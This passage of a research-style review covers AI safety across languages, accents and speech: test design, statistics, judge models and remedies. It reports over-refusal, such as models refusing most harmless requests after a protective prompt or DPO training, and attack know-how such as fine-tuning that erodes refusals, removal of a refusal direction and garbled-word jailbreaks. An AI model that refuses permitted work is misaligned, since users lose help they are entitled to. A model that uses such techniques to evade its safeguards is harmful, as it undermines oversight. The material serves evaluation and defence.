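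The match is poor for Qwen2.5-Omni. Its score fell from about 310 to 37 after training on recordings and to 42 after training on transcripts. The model gave more harmful answers after training on transcripts, but its score at this layer was slightly higher, although the paper describes the suppression as deeper with transcripts. The direction is also doubtful because the original Qwen2.5-Omni had fulfilled only one of the 520 requests, so one side of the comparison was a single example.

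The paper claims that the retrained models still recognised harm. The fixed encoder is weak evidence for this, since an encoder can represent every word of a request without representing that the request is harmful. The models also refused again when given a written instruction to reject harmful requests, which is stronger evidence. A model that no longer recognised harm could hardly have done this unless it had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

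Within each model, the questions and training settings were the same, so whether the data were recordings or transcripts must have produced most of the difference between the two retrained copies. The role of the projector remains a hypothesis. Both speech models use a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Qwen2.5 family, which makes them easier to compare, but their developers trained them on different data, and the team retrained Qwen2.5-Omni at five times the other model's learning rate. To test the projector's role, researchers would need two copies of one speech model that differ only in that part.

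## Designing a test that separates language, accent and speech

SpeechJBB has no typed requests, RedVox has no harmless requests and no fully spoken ones, and the Stanford experiment has no speech. So when a model gives a harmful answer in spoken Italian, these studies can't show how much of the problem comes from Italian, how much from speech and how much from the two together. To find out, researchers would have to give models the same requests in every combination of language and form, then vary accent within each language.

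### Crossing language with speech

The simplest version has four conditions: typed English, spoken English, typed Italian and spoken Italian. The spoken requests should be spoken in full, not split between speech and text as in RedVox. In an invented example, a model fulfils these shares of the harmful requests:

| | Typed | Spoken | Speech penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4% | 8% | 4 points |
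| Italian | 6% | 15% | 9 points |

The speech penalty is the rise from typed to spoken requests. Subtracting the English penalty from the Italian one gives what statisticians call a difference-in-differences:

(15 − 6) − (8 − 4) = 5 percentage points

If the effects of Italian and speech only added together, the rate for spoken Italian would be 10%: the 4% rate for typed English, plus 2 points for Italian and 4 for speech. The actual rate is 15%, so the combination adds another 5 points. A developer with these results should first look at how the model handles Italian speech, since typed Italian is only slightly worse than typed English. The calculation also works for models that are least safe in English, because the effect of Italian can be negative.

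The answer depends partly on the choice of scale. If the rate for spoken Italian were 12%, speech would double the rate in both languages, but the calculation would still assign 2 points to the combination. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish all four rates so that others can try a different scale.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) applies similar calculations to written prompts whose parts are in different languages. The estimates varied, and the paper recommends separate comparisons for each model and language. That would also make sense here, since an average over models could hide a large penalty in one of them. If the test covers many languages, researchers could also add a speech term to the item-response formula that Zhang and colleagues used.

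People usually word a request differently when they speak it. To separate the effect of wording from that of sound, some participants could ask aloud for the same thing in their own words, and a person could type out exactly what they said, including every "um". Comparing the model's responses to the original typed request and the transcript would show the effect of the wording, and comparing its responses to the transcript and the recording would show the effect of the sound.

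### Testing accent within each language

A Glasgow accent has no Italian equivalent, so accent can't be crossed with language in the same way. The test would instead compare accents within each language, for example speakers from Glasgow, Lagos and Mumbai in English, and speakers from Milan, Naples and Bucharest in Italian. Aloufi and colleagues define the relevant kind of fairness as whether a model's safety responses to the same prompt are equally severe for different groups of speakers. Checking this requires a test for differences in both directions, unlike the one in RedVox.

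Several people with each accent should record every request. Otherwise one group could get harder requests than another, as may have happened in RedVox. They should also use similar microphones and rooms, so that differences in recording conditions aren't mistaken for effects of accent.

Researchers also need to check whether the model recognized the words correctly. They could play it each recording again and ask for a transcript, using a separate conversation because the instruction to transcribe could change how the model responds to the request. A model may still recognize a sentence correctly when transcribing it but not when answering it, so the check is imperfect. But if unsafe answers are equally common among well-transcribed recordings in two accents, recognition errors are the likely cause of any overall difference.

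### Making the requests equivalent

The test should pair every harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, as in SpeechJBB and *How I Aligned Your Model*. Both requests should go through the same translation and recording.

Native speakers should check every translation. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) tested five models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of the European Union's 24 official languages. The researchers examined 19 supposedly harmful Latvian prompts that models had accepted and found that two had become harmless in translation. An error rate like that could by itself create a gap of a point or two between languages.

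Models can help check translations, but they don't replace native speakers. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* used two GPT models to check whether each translation preserved the requested action, its target, any constraints and the level of detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro then applied a stricter standard. The team repeated its analysis for Igbo and Swahili using only translations that all three models accepted, and the direction of the results stayed the same. This makes translation errors a less likely explanation for the results, but all three models might miss the same mistake in Igbo.

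A request that fails the checks has to be repaired or removed in every language. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of English and five Indian languages, started with 200 harmful prompts and dropped one from all six languages because the translation model declined to translate it into Hindi. This kept the sets equivalent, but if a translation model declined many prompts, a human translator would be better, because the missing prompts would probably be the most obviously harmful.

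Some requests are unsuitable for comparing safety across languages, even when translated perfectly. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced English song lyrics on request but couldn't reproduce Yoruba ones because it couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba at all. A copyright test would therefore make the model look safer in Yoruba for a reason unrelated to refusal.

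Requests translated from English also cover only the harms chosen for the English test, and the Frontier Model Forum warns against treating multilingual evaluation as translation alone. *AfriGuard* (2026) starts with prompts written in African languages and compares them with their English translations. A test could combine the two approaches by having Italians write half of the requests and English speakers the other half, then translating each half into the other language. If models did worse in Italian only on requests first written in English, the first step would be to check the translations.

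### Recording every outcome

For harmful requests, the test should separately record refusals, answers that are safe by accident, and harmful compliance. For harmless requests, it should separately record over-refusals, useful answers, and off-topic answers. A single combined score could make a model that refuses too little look as good as one that refuses too much. Al Sahili and colleagues compared two such models.

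The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, divides the number of harmful answers by all requests for one measure and by the requests that weren't refused for another. In this invented example, a model receives 100 harmful requests in each condition:

| | Typed English | Spoken Italian |
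|---|---|---|
| Refused | 80 | 40 |
| Safe by accident | 10 | 40 |
| Harmful compliance | 10 | 20 |
| Harmful, as a share of all requests | 10% | 20% |
| Harmful, as a share of requests not refused | 50% | 33% |
| Harmful, as a share of requests understood | 11% | 33% |

Spoken Italian looks twice as dangerous as typed English on the first measure but safer on the second, which is misleading here because the many accidentally safe answers enlarge its denominator. The share of all requests is the best guide to what users would receive, while the share of understood requests better indicates how well refusals carry over. However, the requests a model understands may differ from those it doesn't.

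Researchers might also count only the requests that a model refused in English, to isolate failures that appear when the language changes. But a model that refuses little in English would then be tested only on the requests it refuses most readily. Such choices can have a large effect. In an October 2026 study of 79 languages, nine of ten models changed rank depending on how the study conditioned results on English safety. Results also depend on the scoring procedure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports success rates of 96.0% under one procedure and 2.7% under another for prompts in low-resource languages.

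A fixed limit on answer length could cut off a Tamil answer before it reaches the harmful part, because the same answer takes many more tokens in Indian scripts than in English. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* set a separate limit for each model and language and recorded how often answers still reached that limit.

### How many responses and speakers

Suppose the true rates of harmful compliance are 5.1% in English and 10.0% in Italian, the two headline figures from RedVox. The usual approximation for the number of independent responses needed in each group is:

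n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the rates were equal, the test would still report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. With rates of 0.051 and 0.100, n is about 450.

Recordings by the same person aren't independent. Someone with a quiet voice or a bad microphone may be hard to understand every time. The design effect shows how many times larger the sample has to be as a result:

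design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses per speaker and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same speaker. With 20 responses per speaker and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The test then needs about 880 responses per group, from 44 speakers. With five responses per speaker, it would need about 540 responses but 109 speakers. Finding another speaker usually costs more than asking the same one for another recording, so the best number of responses per speaker depends on the budget. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and a pilot study should measure it.

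Measuring the combination of language and speech takes more data because the calculation uses four uncertain rates instead of two. Detecting the 5-point effect in the first example would take about 930 independent responses in each of the four conditions. Allowing for repeated recordings from each speaker raises this to about 1,530, or 77 speakers in each language with 20 recordings each. Comparing the four versions of each request should reduce these numbers, since some requests are harder to refuse in every form. But if the test has only 400 requests, each condition will include several responses to the same request, and the analysis must also allow for their similarity.

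Showing that accent makes no important difference is harder still. A small test can easily miss a real effect, so a non-significant result isn't enough. Researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, such as 3 percentage points, and show that the true difference is smaller. If the harmful compliance rate were 8% for both accents, a test with 80% power would need about 1,400 independent responses per accent. Responses from the same speaker aren't fully independent, so at 20 responses per speaker, the test would need about 2,700 responses per accent from 137 speakers, far more than the 18 people who recorded in English for RedVox.

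A rate of zero also needs a margin of error. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Llama gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%. If researchers compare many models, languages and accents, some differences will look significant by chance. After *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* adjusted for this, two of its five models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, still tended to accept more harmful prompts in languages with fewer resources. None of the five rejected significantly more harmless prompts in those languages.

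### Asking the same question more than once

Most chat products choose each word with some randomness, so the same model may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers per request, a number they chose after simulating models whose safety differed in one known way. That difference accounted for 24% of the variation in the simulated results with one answer per request, 73% with ten and more than 85% with 30. Collecting several answers matters most in low-resource languages, where the models' answers varied most.

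*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* turned off the randomness in the models' answers and collected one answer per prompt. This makes the results easier to repeat, but it can miss a harmful answer that a model would otherwise give one time in five.

Repeated answers are easy to collect because they require no new recordings, but they can't replace more requests or more speakers. If answers to the same recording have a correlation of 0.7, ten of them provide only about as much information as 1.4 independent answers. They can show precisely how a model responds to one woman from Naples, but they don't show how it responds to Neapolitans in general.

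### Checking the judge models

A test of this size would produce too many answers for people to label, so a judge model would have to label most of them. Its errors matter most when its error rate differs between conditions. If it missed a fifth of the harmful answers in Italian and none in English, the measured Italian rates in the first example would fall from 6% and 15% to 4.8% and 12%, and the effect of the combination would appear to be 3.2 percentage points instead of 5.

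Native speakers therefore need to label a sample of answers from every condition without seeing the judge's labels. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but relied on Google Translate to check answers in other languages. Machine translation usually reveals detailed instructions for a crime, but it is less reliable for an indirect refusal whose meaning depends on tone or custom.

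Some judge models often fail to give a valid verdict in certain languages. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured how well judge models predict which of two answers people prefer. Phi-4-mini gave a valid verdict only 1.9% of the time in Yoruba and 45.9% of the time in Norwegian, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 12.9% of the time in Yoruba. If researchers discarded the invalid verdicts, a result for Yoruba could rest on 2% of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge in six of the seven languages and almost tied for first in Urdu, but its score ranged from 41.6 in French to 65.5 in Hindi. These scores concern preferences rather than safety, so they can't show which judge would label refusals best, but they show that a good average can hide large differences between languages. Similarly, *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports judge agreement above 86% on average but only about 72% in lower-resource languages.

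A second judge from another company is a useful check. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, a second judge relabelled 7,200 answers, and the measured effects changed by at most 2.5 points. A change of that size matters little for a 20-point effect but could halve a 5-point one. For *How I Aligned Your Model*, judges from other model families relabelled 5,000 answers. These checks can't detect errors that the judges share, which is another reason to include native speakers.

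A random sample may contain too few examples of a rare outcome to test how well a judge recognises it. Savoldi and colleagues report that their judge scored 0.94 out of 1 at recognising whether an answer addressed the request, a distinction used to identify answers that are safe only by accident. But human annotators found only 3.6% of the answers unrelated, which is nine answers in a sample of 250, or about two per language. A better sample would include extra answers that the judge had marked as unrelated and some from recordings that the model had transcribed badly. Researchers could then weight the results to match the full set.

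People also disagree about some answers, which limits how accurate a judge can appear. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Savoldi and colleagues' annotators scored 0.65 when they sorted answers into safe, controversial and unsafe, and 0.78 when controversial and unsafe were merged. Researchers whose test depends on distinguishing controversial from unsafe answers should publish results with the two labels both separate and merged.

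Judges that read only transcripts can also miss speech recognition errors. Savoldi and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe the spoken requests for GPT-5.5. If Whisper and the tested model mishear the paracetamol question in the same way, the model's reassuring answer will look correct to the judge. The judge should therefore receive the speaker's exact words, from the script or a human transcript. Transcripts also leave out the speaker's fear, anger and age, so people need to listen to any recording in which the voice should affect the answer. They should listen to some spoken answers too, because a dose that is correct in the transcript may be unclear in the audio.

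### Recorded, donated and synthetic voices

Researchers have the most control over real speech when they record volunteers reading a script. They know the exact words, can balance the accents and can repeat failed recordings. But people reading aloud sound different from people asking for help, and many don't want recordings of themselves making harmful requests to become public.

Researchers could also use donated speech, such as calls to an advice line whose callers have agreed to share them. These recordings would contain the hesitations, background noise and unplanned wording that scripted ones lack. But they would include few clearly harmful requests, and no two callers would ask for exactly the same thing, so most couldn't be part of the crossed comparison. Calls about health can also identify a person even after her name has been removed. Donated recordings would be most useful for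 checking over-refusal and mishearing in realistic conditions.

Synthetic speech is the cheapest way to produce thousands of matching recordings, and nobody has to say anything harmful aloud. To measure how much the flaws in synthetic voices matter, researchers could record people with several accents reading harmless requests, clone their voices with permission, and generate the same requests in the cloned voices. If a model responded differently to the clones, its responses to cloned harmful requests would be poor evidence about real speakers. Similar responses would make the clones more credible, but researchers would still need a smaller set of real harmful recordings, because the model could respond differently to clones when the requests are harmful. If the comparison used the same models and requests for both kinds of voice, it would also help explain why accent effects on refusal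 have looked strong with synthetic voices and mostly small with recorded ones.

Savoldi and colleagues suggest a platform where developers submit their models for testing while the recordings stay private. The platform would have let them use the recordings they couldn't release, but they had no long-term funding for it. Keeping the test private would also make it harder for developers to train on the questions, deliberately or not.

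The privacy guarantee would be strongest for open models, which the platform could run on its own computers. To test a model that a company won't hand over, the platform would have to send the recordings to the company's service, and speakers would depend on the company's promise to delete them. Keeping the recordings private would also prevent outside researchers from checking for bad recordings or mislabelled accents. The platform could let approved auditors listen on site, and publish the typed requests that are safe to release along with the labels for each answer. Before agreeing to record, participants should know that auditors and some companies may have access to their recordings, even if the recordings are never published.

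## Trials of remedies

A developer whose model gives harmful answers in spoken Italian can train the model further or add a separate check. Further training affects every answer, including answers to harmless questions. A check leaves the model unchanged but fails when the check mistranscribes or mistranslates a request. Researchers have tried both, mostly on typed requests.

### Safety examples in more languages

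The most direct remedy is to add safety examples in the languages that lack them. Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe at the Margins* that only 3% of Llama 3's example answers are in languages other than English, so there is plenty of room to add more.

A translation model may refuse to translate harmful English examples. *How I Aligned Your Model* avoids this problem by using templates. A language model replaces the words that make a request harmful with a labelled gap, so "How do I buy a pistol without a licence?" might become "How do I buy [weapon] without a licence?" The method then translates this fairly innocent sentence and fills the gap in the new language. One template can produce a harmful request, a version that names something specific to the country, and a harmless version about buying a fishing rod. The method produced about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages from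 2,500 English requests.

Safety experts who spoke 11 of the languages rated samples of the prompts and found them natural (4.43 out of 5). They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. This disagreement is a problem for training as well as testing, because a model trained to answer every prompt labeled "harmless" would learn to answer some that people consider harmful.

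The paper reports that training on these prompts made models more resistant to attack and reduced over-refusal in multilingual tests. No training prompt shares an English original with a test prompt, which guards against memorisation. But the same pipeline generated both sets, so the gains could be smaller on requests that Italians wrote themselves.

Local details exposed some failures that translation missed, but on both of the paper's test sets, seven of the eight models in its main comparison gave harmful answers less often to localised requests than to translated ones. The averages don't cover quite the same requests, because the localised sets include only those into which a local term fitted naturally.

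The benefit of multilingual training can be uneven, as a smaller trial shows. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on XSafety requests, once with example answers and once with ranked pairs, as baselines for its own method. The table shows harmful compliance rates on MultiJail.

| Language | Before | After example answers | After ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
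| Italian | 14.0% | 6.0% | 8.9% |
| Vietnamese | 10.5% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Arabic | 12.7% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Korean | 13.3% | 5.7% | 10.5% |
| Thai | 9.5% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Bengali | 22.2% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Swahili | 94.9% | 96.2% | 94.9% |
| Javanese | 19.7% | 35.9% | 23.2% |

Of these eight languages, XSafety contains only Arabic and Bengali. The improvements in Italian, Korean and Thai therefore suggest that the effects of safety training can spread to languages outside the training data. They didn't spread to Swahili, and Javanese got much worse with example answers. On a second set of requests, however, the Javanese rate fell slightly, from 18.0% to 16.6%.

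The Swahili figures are suspicious. A model that complies with a fifth of requests in Javanese is unlikely to comply with 95% in Swahili, and the judge may have marked incoherent answers as harmful. If the figures are right, neither kind of training helped Swahili speakers.

### Preference training

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a common way to train on ranked pairs. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is for each pair:

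L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x))])

Here x is the request, y₊ is the better answer and y₋ is the worse one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a copy of the model frozen before this stage. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely training has made an answer. The function σ again turns any number into a probability. With a smaller β, the model tends to move further from the frozen copy, because the answers' probabilities have to change more before the loss levels off.

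When training starts, the model and the copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes a warning about paracetamol four times as likely and the harmful answer half as likely, the difference between the logarithms becomes log 8, or 2.08. With β = 0.1, the value Lim and colleagues used, the loss falls to 0.59.

For a speech model, x in the formula can be a recording instead of text, such as one of someone asking in Italian whether she can take more Tachipirina than the leaflet recommends. The two answers can stay in writing, because the model only has to calculate how likely each one is, given the recording. A developer could also reuse one pair of answers for a typed question and twenty recordings of it.

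DPO needs a good and a bad answer to each request, and such pairs are scarce in many languages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an alternative called MPO, which doesn't need pairs in each target language. MPO measures how strongly a model prefers safe answers to unsafe ones in a well-resourced language, usually English, and trains the model to have a similar preference in other languages. They report that it consistently beat DPO on multilingual safety tests. But English is a poor target for a model that is least safe in English, as the Grok models in the Stanford experiment were.

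*Who Bridges Safety?* concentrates safety training on the parts of a model that process harmful requests across several languages. Its method led to lower average harmful compliance than DPO, MPO and several other methods on two test sets. On MultiJail, the rate fell from 49.5% to 10.8% in one lower-resource language and from 37.8% to 5.7% in another, though a model could also achieve such large drops by refusing nearly everything.

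Safety can also be transferred without further training. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) moved or blended layers from a model trained for safety in English into models trained for low-resource languages. The combined models gave fewer harmful answers on MultiJail and did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge, reading and mathematics.

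Training a model to copy a stronger model's refusals can make it less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a project that trained open models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on the unfiltered answers raised harmful compliance by up to 16.6 percentage points, because some of o1-mini's refusals were ambiguous and gave the models an unclear training signal. Removing those refusals made the increase smaller.

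### The Singlish trial

Lim and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's government technology agency, ran one of the more informative trials on a non-standard variety of English, using text that Singaporeans had written. Their model, SEA-Lion, was a version of Llama 3 8B adapted for Southeast Asian languages and had no explicit safety training.

The researchers took harmless and toxic posts from a local web forum and Singaporean sections of Reddit, then put each post into one of 21 prompts, such as an instruction to continue a conversation between two Singaporeans. For the toxic posts, the good answers were refusals that GPT-4o wrote using a list of harmful Singlish terms, and the bad answers were SEA-Lion's original replies. For the harmless posts, SEA-Lion's original replies were the good answers.

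The team trained versions of the model on 25,000 prompts, half of them harmless, and tested them on another 25,000. Besides training on example answers and using DPO, they tried KTO. KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, so it can learn from harmless prompts that have one good answer and no bad one.

| Training | Toxic replies to toxic prompts | Toxic prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
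|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Example answers | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| Example answers, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Example answers, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Example answers, then KTO on toxic prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

Training on example answers produced most of the drop in toxicity in Singlish. Adding KTO lowered the rate by only about one more percentage point, although it cut the rate from 9.8% to 5.9% on a separate English test of insults to minorities.

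DPO alone made the model refuse more than two thirds of harmless prompts, but the last row suggests that the formula wasn't the main reason. KTO had a similar problem when the team removed its harmless prompts. A model trained only on prompts that deserve a refusal can do well in training by refusing everything. A developer using DPO could avoid this by adding harmless prompts in which a helpful answer ranks above a refusal. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for including harmless prompts than for preferring KTO to DPO.

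The paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%. However, the true improvement may be larger than 83%. The best version refused 99.6% of toxic prompts, so nearly all of its replies scored as toxic must also have been refusals. LionGuard, the Singlish classifier that scored the replies, may have flagged refusals because they repeated or described the offensive words.

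The label "toxic" also covers some fairly mild remarks. One example in the paper is a joke that Singaporeans prefer cheap things to good ones, which uses a mildly rude word for them. Many Singaporeans would find a model prudish for refusing to chat about this, but the refusal counts as a success here.

The model's scores on six general tests fell modestly, by 2.9% on average, mostly because it became worse at following precise instructions (from 78.7 to 71.5). Those tests were in English, so they can't show whether its ordinary Singlish answers got worse. The trial was also limited to one model and typed text, and it covered offensive conversation more than dangerous advice. It is good evidence for using native text and harmless examples, but it provides no evidence about speech in a Singaporean accent.

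### Training on spoken requests

A developer could have synthetic voices read each safety example in many accents and pair every recording of that example with the same answer. This should teach the model to ignore accent when deciding whether to refuse. The recordings would have to include harmless requests in every accent too. If the recordings in Nigerian accents were mostly harmful requests, for example, the model could learn to refuse requests because they were spoken in a Nigerian accent.

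Synthetic accents may be too unrealistic for training on them to work with real speakers. Ordinary recordings of accented speech could improve recognition instead, but *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* found that training on harmless audio can weaken refusals. Including some harmful requests paired with good answers would be prudent.

Another approach builds on the common practice of training a speech model to answer a recording as a text model answers the transcript. Instead of copying only the finished answer, the speech model can learn to give each possible next token the same probability as the text model does:

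L = Σₜ KL(P(yₜ | transcript, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ P(yₜ | recording, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

KL measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first and is zero when they match. The sum runs over the tokens of the answer. Nobody has to write refusals, because the text model supplies them whenever a recording contains a harmful request.

This method copies the text model's faults along with its refusals. In the invented example that compared typed and spoken requests, perfect matching would lower the harmful compliance rate for speech from 8% to 4% in English and from 15% to 6% in Italian. That would close the gap between speech and text but leave the one between the languages. The developer could instead give the text model an English translation of the Italian transcript and aim for 4% in both languages. But this would introduce translation errors and make things worse for a model that is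 least safe in English.

The closest evidence comes from Xiang and colleagues, who trained on synthetic English dialogue. Most refusals carried over to speech, but the researchers did not test other languages or real accents. In June 2026, Ceccatelli and colleagues still listed safety training on non-English and code-switched speech as a direction to explore.

Lin and colleagues developed SARSteer, a method that avoids retraining. It pushes a speech model's activations towards refusal as the model answers, and is designed to remove the part of the push that would affect harmless requests. It needs access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it.

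### Filters that read the transcript

A filter is easier to add than new training. It transcribes the caller's words and passes the text to a guardrail model, a separate classifier that looks for harmful content. If the classifier finds any, the service blocks the request before the main model answers.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests that the recogniser has transcribed correctly, and misses all the others.

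| | Accent the recogniser handles well | Accent it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests transcribed correctly | 97% | 85% |
| Harmful requests caught | 92% | 81% |
| Harmful requests missed | 8% | 19% |

The classifier works equally well for both groups, but it misses more than twice as many requests from the second. A better classifier would help only a little, because one that caught every correctly transcribed request would still miss 15% of requests from the second group. Better transcription could raise the share caught in that group to 92%, the same as in the first.

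The assumption is pessimistic, because a transcript with one wrong word may still look harmful. The effect of a miss also depends on the system's design. In a cascade, the model receives the same faulty transcript as the filter and may give a useless answer. An end-to-end model processes the recording itself, so it may correctly interpret words that were transcribed wrongly for the filter.

Filters also block harmless requests by mistake. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks 999 harmless requests and at most 100 harmful ones. If mishearing doubled that error rate for speakers with a particular accent, they would have twice as many harmless requests blocked.

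When the classifier handles a language badly, the service can translate the transcript into English before classifying it. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) describes this as a widely used strategy and warns that translation can change or lose the harmful intent. If translation preserved that intent in 90% of correctly transcribed requests, the filter in the example would catch only 83% of requests from the first group and 73% from the second. Research on detecting toxicity in low-resource languages has found that translation can still be worthwhile when the classifier barely works in the original language.

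### Guardrail models for languages and sounds

A multilingual guardrail model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, avoids the translation step. Savoldi and colleagues compared Qwen3Guard with GPT-5.5 when choosing a judge for RedVox, and found that GPT-5.5 agreed more closely with the human labels.

This comparison isn't entirely fair to Qwen3Guard as a filter. GPT-5.5 was given examples in each language and didn't have to respond quickly, while a guardrail on a phone call has to be fast and cheap. The test also covered models' answers rather than callers' requests. Still, the result is a reason to check a multilingual guardrail in each language before relying on it. The Singlish trial suggests another reason, since even a classifier built for one variety of English seems to have marked many refusals as toxic.

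A transcript can't show that the speaker is a child or that someone is screaming in the background. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) therefore combines two checks. One analyzes the audio for sounds such as a child's voice, an imitation of a celebrity or a weapon being handled. The other transcribes the speech and classifies the text. The system then applies the service's rules to the combined results, so it can block combinations such as a child's voice with sexual content.

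The team tested AudioGuard on more than 10,000 clips in 17 languages. They report that it was 15% more accurate than Gemini 3 acting as a guardrail and took about half as long. They also found that training on one language could improve its performance in others.

The way the test set was built makes it less useful for comparing accents or languages. Its speech was translated with Google Translate and generated with synthetic voices, and it includes only clips that sounded natural and intelligible. It also excludes harmful clips that an ordinary transcript filter had already caught, which makes the test harder but means that ordinary filters would look worse on it than in normal use.

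### A protective prompt

The easiest remedy to apply is a written instruction that accompanies every request. Ceccatelli and colleagues tried this on all nine models in SpeechJBB, instructing each to turn anything unclear into a coherent request in English and then confirm what the speaker meant before responding. The table shows the share of requests that each model fulfilled, averaged over single languages and mixtures.

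| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 7.7% | 75.8% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 3n | 8.2% | 3.1% | 44.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 8.6% | 3.3% | 74.9% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 9.7% | 83.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 12.1% | 6.7% | 72.9% | 19.3% |
| SALMONN 13B | 17.7% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 19.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 25.4% | 21.8% | 45.7% | 20.9% |
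| Gemma 4 | 29.2% | 7.7% | 74.0% | 22.3% |
| Voxtral | 48.3% | 21.8% | 83.4% | 22.0% |

Seven of the nine models refused more harmful requests with the prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and SALMONN refused fewer. All nine became less useful. GPT-4o's refusal rate for harmful requests rose by only 1.6 percentage points, while the share of harmless requests it fulfilled fell by 75.5 points. With the prompt, it refused harmless requests about as often as harmful ones (89.3% and 88.2%).

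The prompt cut Voxtral's harmful compliance rate by more than half, but the model then fulfilled harmful and harmless requests equally often. It had become less willing to help with anything, and was no better at recognising harm.

Part of the loss may come from the test. The judge could label a clarifying question such as "Do you mean the dose on the leaflet?" as off-topic because it doesn't yet answer the request, although a real caller could just say yes. Off-topic answers to harmless requests rose for six of the models. Such labels can't explain GPT-4o's result, because nearly all of its loss came from outright refusals.

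The team also tried the prompt on requests with made-up words scattered around the harmful terms, increasing the word count by half. Adding the prompt made eight of the nine models refuse these garbled requests more often, including GPT-4o (from 67.7% to 75.7%). It therefore offered some protection against this trick, with the same loss of usefulness. The team emphasises that GPT-4o and Gemini refused the garbled requests with the prompt less often than ordinary requests without it, but that comparison changes both the requests and the prompt.

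### What safety training costs in each language

Refusals are the most visible side effect of a remedy, but a model can also answer a harmless question and leave out the useful part. For example, someone who asks for the maximum dose on a medicine's leaflet might get the figure if they ask in English but only a suggestion to see a doctor if they ask in Korean.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to measure both kinds of loss. They took four large open models and compared each with a copy from which someone had removed the refusal direction. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The questions were in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, with 300 per language. GPT-5-mini then chose the more helpful answer. The safety cost is how often the version without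 refusals won, with allowance for ties and narrow wins:

cost in a language = P(the version without refusals is more helpful)

| Model | English | Mean of the other five languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 points |

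The cost was higher than in English in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and language, including all ten for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the cost is consistently higher for non-English users, but for Qwen3 it was lower than in English in all five languages, and the results for Llama 3.3 were mixed.

A score of 50% means the two versions were equally helpful. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 averaged below 50% both in English and in the other languages, so the judge usually preferred the version that could still refuse, though that version's advantage was smaller outside English. Removing the refusal direction may have damaged those models in other ways.

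Several checks support the difference between languages but also reduce it. When the team compared only answers of similar length, the gap fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma 3 and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5. On 300 ordinary questions that don't sound dangerous, it fell to 6.2 points for Gemma 3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5. The gap therefore seems to come mostly from questions near the boundary of what a model should refuse. Differences in refusals explained little of the gap on two of the three question sets. When both versions answered, the judge's preference usually depended on practical detail and how much of the subject an answer covered.

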